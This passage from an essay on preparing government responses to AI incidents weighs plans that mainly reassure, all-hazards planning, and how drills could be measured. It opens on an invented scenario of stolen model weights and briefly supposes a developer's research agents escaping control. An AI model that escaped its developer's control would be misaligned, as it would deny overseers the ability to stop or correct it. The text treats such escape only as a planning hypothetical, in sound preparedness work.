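At hour 60 one of the four explanations turns out to be partly right. The water companies' failure came from a supplier's faulty update and had nothing to do with the hospitals. CISA has spent two days investigating a possible connection between the two, although the water companies needed help anyway. At hour 72 officials have stopped the attack, but they still don't know who was behind it or whether another copy of the weights exists. Calder's research network stays offline until the independent team can account for its agents.

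### Plans that mainly reassure

In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans that promise control over disasters nobody knows how to control "fantasy documents". He argued that organisations write them largely to convince others, and sometimes themselves, that they can cope. In one of his cases, the oil industry promised to have equipment at the scene of a large Alaskan spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was awaiting repairs and took more than 12 hours to arrive. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died years earlier.

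An AI plan could easily have the same faults. It might include a step to "contain the stolen weights", although nobody knows how to do this once copies have spread. Mengesha accepts that a registry could create false confidence, and that organisations might file responses they have no capacity or intention to carry out. A crisis exercise participant quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could develop one.

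Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls kill switches, export controls and limits on who may use a model futile. Most of them work only within one country and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. This is a strong objection to any plan built around controlling the model, but a much weaker one to paper medicine orders, tested backups and spare pumps, which work even if the attackers keep the model.

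The best way to keep a response plan from making unrealistic promises is to include what nobody can do. For example, stating that there is no reliable way to recall stolen model weights gives officials a reason to fund prevention and repairs. For each action the plan does promise, it should name a person who has carried it out in a drill.

Some evidence also suggests that rehearsed plans help. In 1987 emergency services in Sioux City, Iowa, practised for the crash of a large airliner and then improved their procedures. Two years later a crippled DC-10 crash-landed there, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Luck also helped, because National Guard members were on duty at the airport and a shift change had doubled the number of staff at the hospitals. No one can say how many people the drill saved. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise, found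 that established relationships were key to effective coordination. Much of a plan's benefit may therefore come from the relationships people build while writing and rehearsing it.

### Is all-hazards planning enough?

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli distinguished the demands created by a particular hazard from those created by any large response. A flood requires sandbags and an epidemic requires vaccines, but both require communication, coordination and someone to make decisions. Response failures often involve these shared tasks, so supporters of all-hazards planning can reasonably argue that money for an AI plan would do more good if spent on the general response system.

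Ordinary emergency plans can handle most of the consequences of an AI incident. In the invented example, the hospitals' paper forms and HHS's help with patients both come from such plans. The differences listed in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, such as speed and uncertain attribution, make the tasks AI incidents share with other emergencies harder, but they do not justify replacing the whole system.

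No general plan would have covered whether CISA's duty officer should let Calder's network disconnect, who should check Calder's account of the missing logs, or when Calder's agents could run again. This gap is important but narrow, which supports writing an annex of perhaps 20 pages rather than a plan of several hundred. A short annex is also easier to update after each new generation of models.

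### What a drill would have to measure

Participants often leave an exercise feeling better prepared, but Clarke argues that plans can produce this feeling even when they don't work. A useful drill would measure what people and equipment did.

Some of the tests are simple. An organiser could call every number in the plan at 3 a.m. on a random night and record how many people answered within 15 minutes and knew what they were authorised to do. The developer could run a harmless test agent on a real research network, disconnect the network, and measure the time from the first alert to the agent's last action. Investigators could request a log from nine days earlier and see whether it still existed. Small numbers of tests can mislead. If all 20 calls succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a system that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of passing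 all 20 (0.86²⁰).

Judging the players' decisions is harder. The organisers could run the Calder scenario with several endings, so that the players cannot learn the expected answer. In one the model is stolen, in another Calder's agents have escaped, and in a third the only problems are a faulty update and a lost log. The organisers should count harmful false alarms as well as missed emergencies, since otherwise a team that disconnects everything in every run would get a perfect score. They should also check whether, and how quickly, the players corrected a wrong guess.

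Some teams would have to play without the plan to show that it made the difference. Suppose 50 per cent of teams without the plan make the right main decisions, compared with 80 per cent of teams with it. Governments would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level. RAND ran its exercise on uncontrolled agents only four times. Governments could get useful results sooner by comparing how long teams take and how many errors they make, because each session produces many such measurements. Even a good result would apply only to incidents resembling the scenarios.

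The organisers take the final measurement months later by repeating the steps that failed. They should use different staff for the repeat, since those who took part the first time may have changed jobs before an incident happens. An agency gains more from a drill that exposes ten faults, if it fixes nine of them, than from one that exposes none because the scenario was easy. In July 2004 federal and Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived 13 months later.
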